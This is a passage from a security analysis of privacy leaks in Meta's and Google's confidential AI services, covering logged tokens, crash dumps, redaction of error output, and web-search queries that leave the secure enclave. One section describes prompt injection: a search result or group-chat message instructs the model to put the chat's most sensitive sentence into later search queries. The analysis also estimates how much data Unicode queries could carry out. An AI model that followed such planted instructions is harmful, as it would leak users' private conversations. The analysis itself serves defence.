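A filter in the guest does not affect the phone, where Hess and colleagues found that the WhatsApp app logged tokens and replies (TOB-WAPI-5). They rated the finding below medium severity, which seems reasonable because the phone already holds the user's messages, and anyone with full control of it can read them directly.

The risk increases if the log leaves the phone, for example when a user attaches it to a bug report. If a log from a known user contains a credential token, anyone with both the log and the gateway's records can search the records for that token and find the user's requests, despite the blind signature. They don't need a special key or any of the timing methods described earlier.

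A logged reply is a plain-text copy of something the service otherwise encrypts. If a user deletes a chat, or its messages disappear automatically, a logged summary of the chat may remain.

Meta's October 2026 white paper describes limits on what the app logs before the gateway selects a machine. These limits should cover the token, which the phone has presented by then, but they don't clearly cover the reply, which arrives afterwards. The safest rule would be never to log either. Engineers would normally need only an error code and the step that failed to diagnose a failed connection.

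### Crash reports in Google's service

A crash can expose more than any log line, because many systems respond by saving a core dump, a copy of the program's memory that developers use to work out what went wrong. On an AI server, the dump may contain the prompts and answers of every user the program was serving, along with its encryption keys. An insider who can cause a crash at the right moment could then get this data without breaking into the program.

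Anderson and colleagues reviewed how Google handles crashes in Private AI Compute and reported that Google had disabled core dumps. Disabling them removes the largest leak but makes rare faults harder to explain, particularly those that depend on unusual input.

Standard error was still visible. Programs print warnings and error messages there, often including the last message before a crash. These messages can quote a user's input, as in the Python example, or reveal a memory address, as in the vLLM flaw.

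Google responded by explaining how it redacts this output. Redaction is the reverse of Meta's allowlist:

| | Allowlist | Redaction |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves by default | Nothing | Everything |
| What the developers have to foresee | Every line they will need | Every form that private data can take |
| What happens if they miss something | Engineers lack information | Private data leaves |

Redaction works best for data with a fixed format. A program can recognise most email addresses and card numbers, but it can't reliably recognise that "she still hasn't told her husband" is private. Redaction is more dependable if developers label each piece of user data in the program, which removes the guesswork. Even then, someone may forget a label, or a library from outside Google may print unlabelled text.

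Google's choice is easier to defend for crashes than for routine logs, because nobody can list in advance every message that a failing program might print. But outsiders could not inspect Google's binaries at the time of the audit, so they could not check the redaction. A stricter design would keep standard error inside the TEE and export only an error code and the location in the program. Engineers could then reproduce the fault on a test machine with invented data.

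### Web searches that leave on purpose

Unlike the channels described so far, which help engineers, web search is for users, and it can't work unless some information leaves the TEE. Meta allows the model at most five plain-text queries per prompt, each limited to 100 characters.

These limits prevent bulk copying. The five queries allowed per prompt can carry 500 characters, so an attacker who had taken control of the model's output would need 100 queries, and therefore 20 user prompts, to send a chat of 10,000 characters. If the limit counts characters and allows any script, the attacker could send more per query. Unicode, the standard character set, has more than 150,000 characters, so each can represent about 17 bits. Five queries could then carry about 1,200 characters of plain English at 7 bits each. A limit in bytes would prevent this.

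The limits can't prevent the disclosure of a short secret, and most secrets are short. This query has only 73 characters:

`can a school bus driver in Leeds keep working after an epilepsy diagnosis`

The search query contains a health condition, an occupation and a city, and a helpful model might send it without anyone attacking the service or breaking a rule. A shorter length limit would barely help, since "epilepsy bus driver Leeds" reveals nearly as much and may produce worse results.

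Removing the user's identity offers some protection, but a query can still identify the user, for instance if it mentions a name or a small village. Queries from the same prompt are also sent within a short time of each other. If Meta's servers can link them, they could combine a place from one query with an employer from another and an illness from a third.

Timing can help identify the user behind a query that doesn't name them. For features that bypass the relay, an insider may be able to see which IP addresses are connected to a machine. If a query leaves that machine moments after a particular user sends a prompt, the insider has good reason to connect the two. The evidence is weaker when more people are using the machine at the time.

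#### Results that steer the next search

Search results bring text from strangers into the TEE, and a web page may contain hidden instructions to the model, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose the first result instructs the model to use the most sensitive sentence in the chat as its next search query. If the model receives each set of results before it writes the next query, and follows the instruction, it can leak up to 400 characters through its four remaining queries. A message in a group chat could contain the same kind of instruction and exploit all five queries.

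Those queries go to Meta's servers and the search engine, so the person who wrote the instruction would not normally see them. The attack is most useful to someone who can already read the queries, such as an insider at Meta or the search company. The fixed destination helps because a model that could open any web address it wrote could put the secret in the address and send it straight to the attacker's site.

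Meta could reduce what leaves the machine by having the phone show each query and ask the user to approve it. Only the user can judge whether "epilepsy" is a general question or reveals something private, but a prompt before every search would be tiresome, and many people would approve without reading. A filter inside the TEE could remove names, phone numbers and addresses without interrupting the user, but it would miss the bus driver query, which contains only ordinary words.

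Attestation covers the software in the TEE but not Meta's ordinary servers or the search engine, so once a query leaves the TEE, how long they keep it depends on their own policies. Users who want the TEE's full protection for a conversation have to turn web search off.
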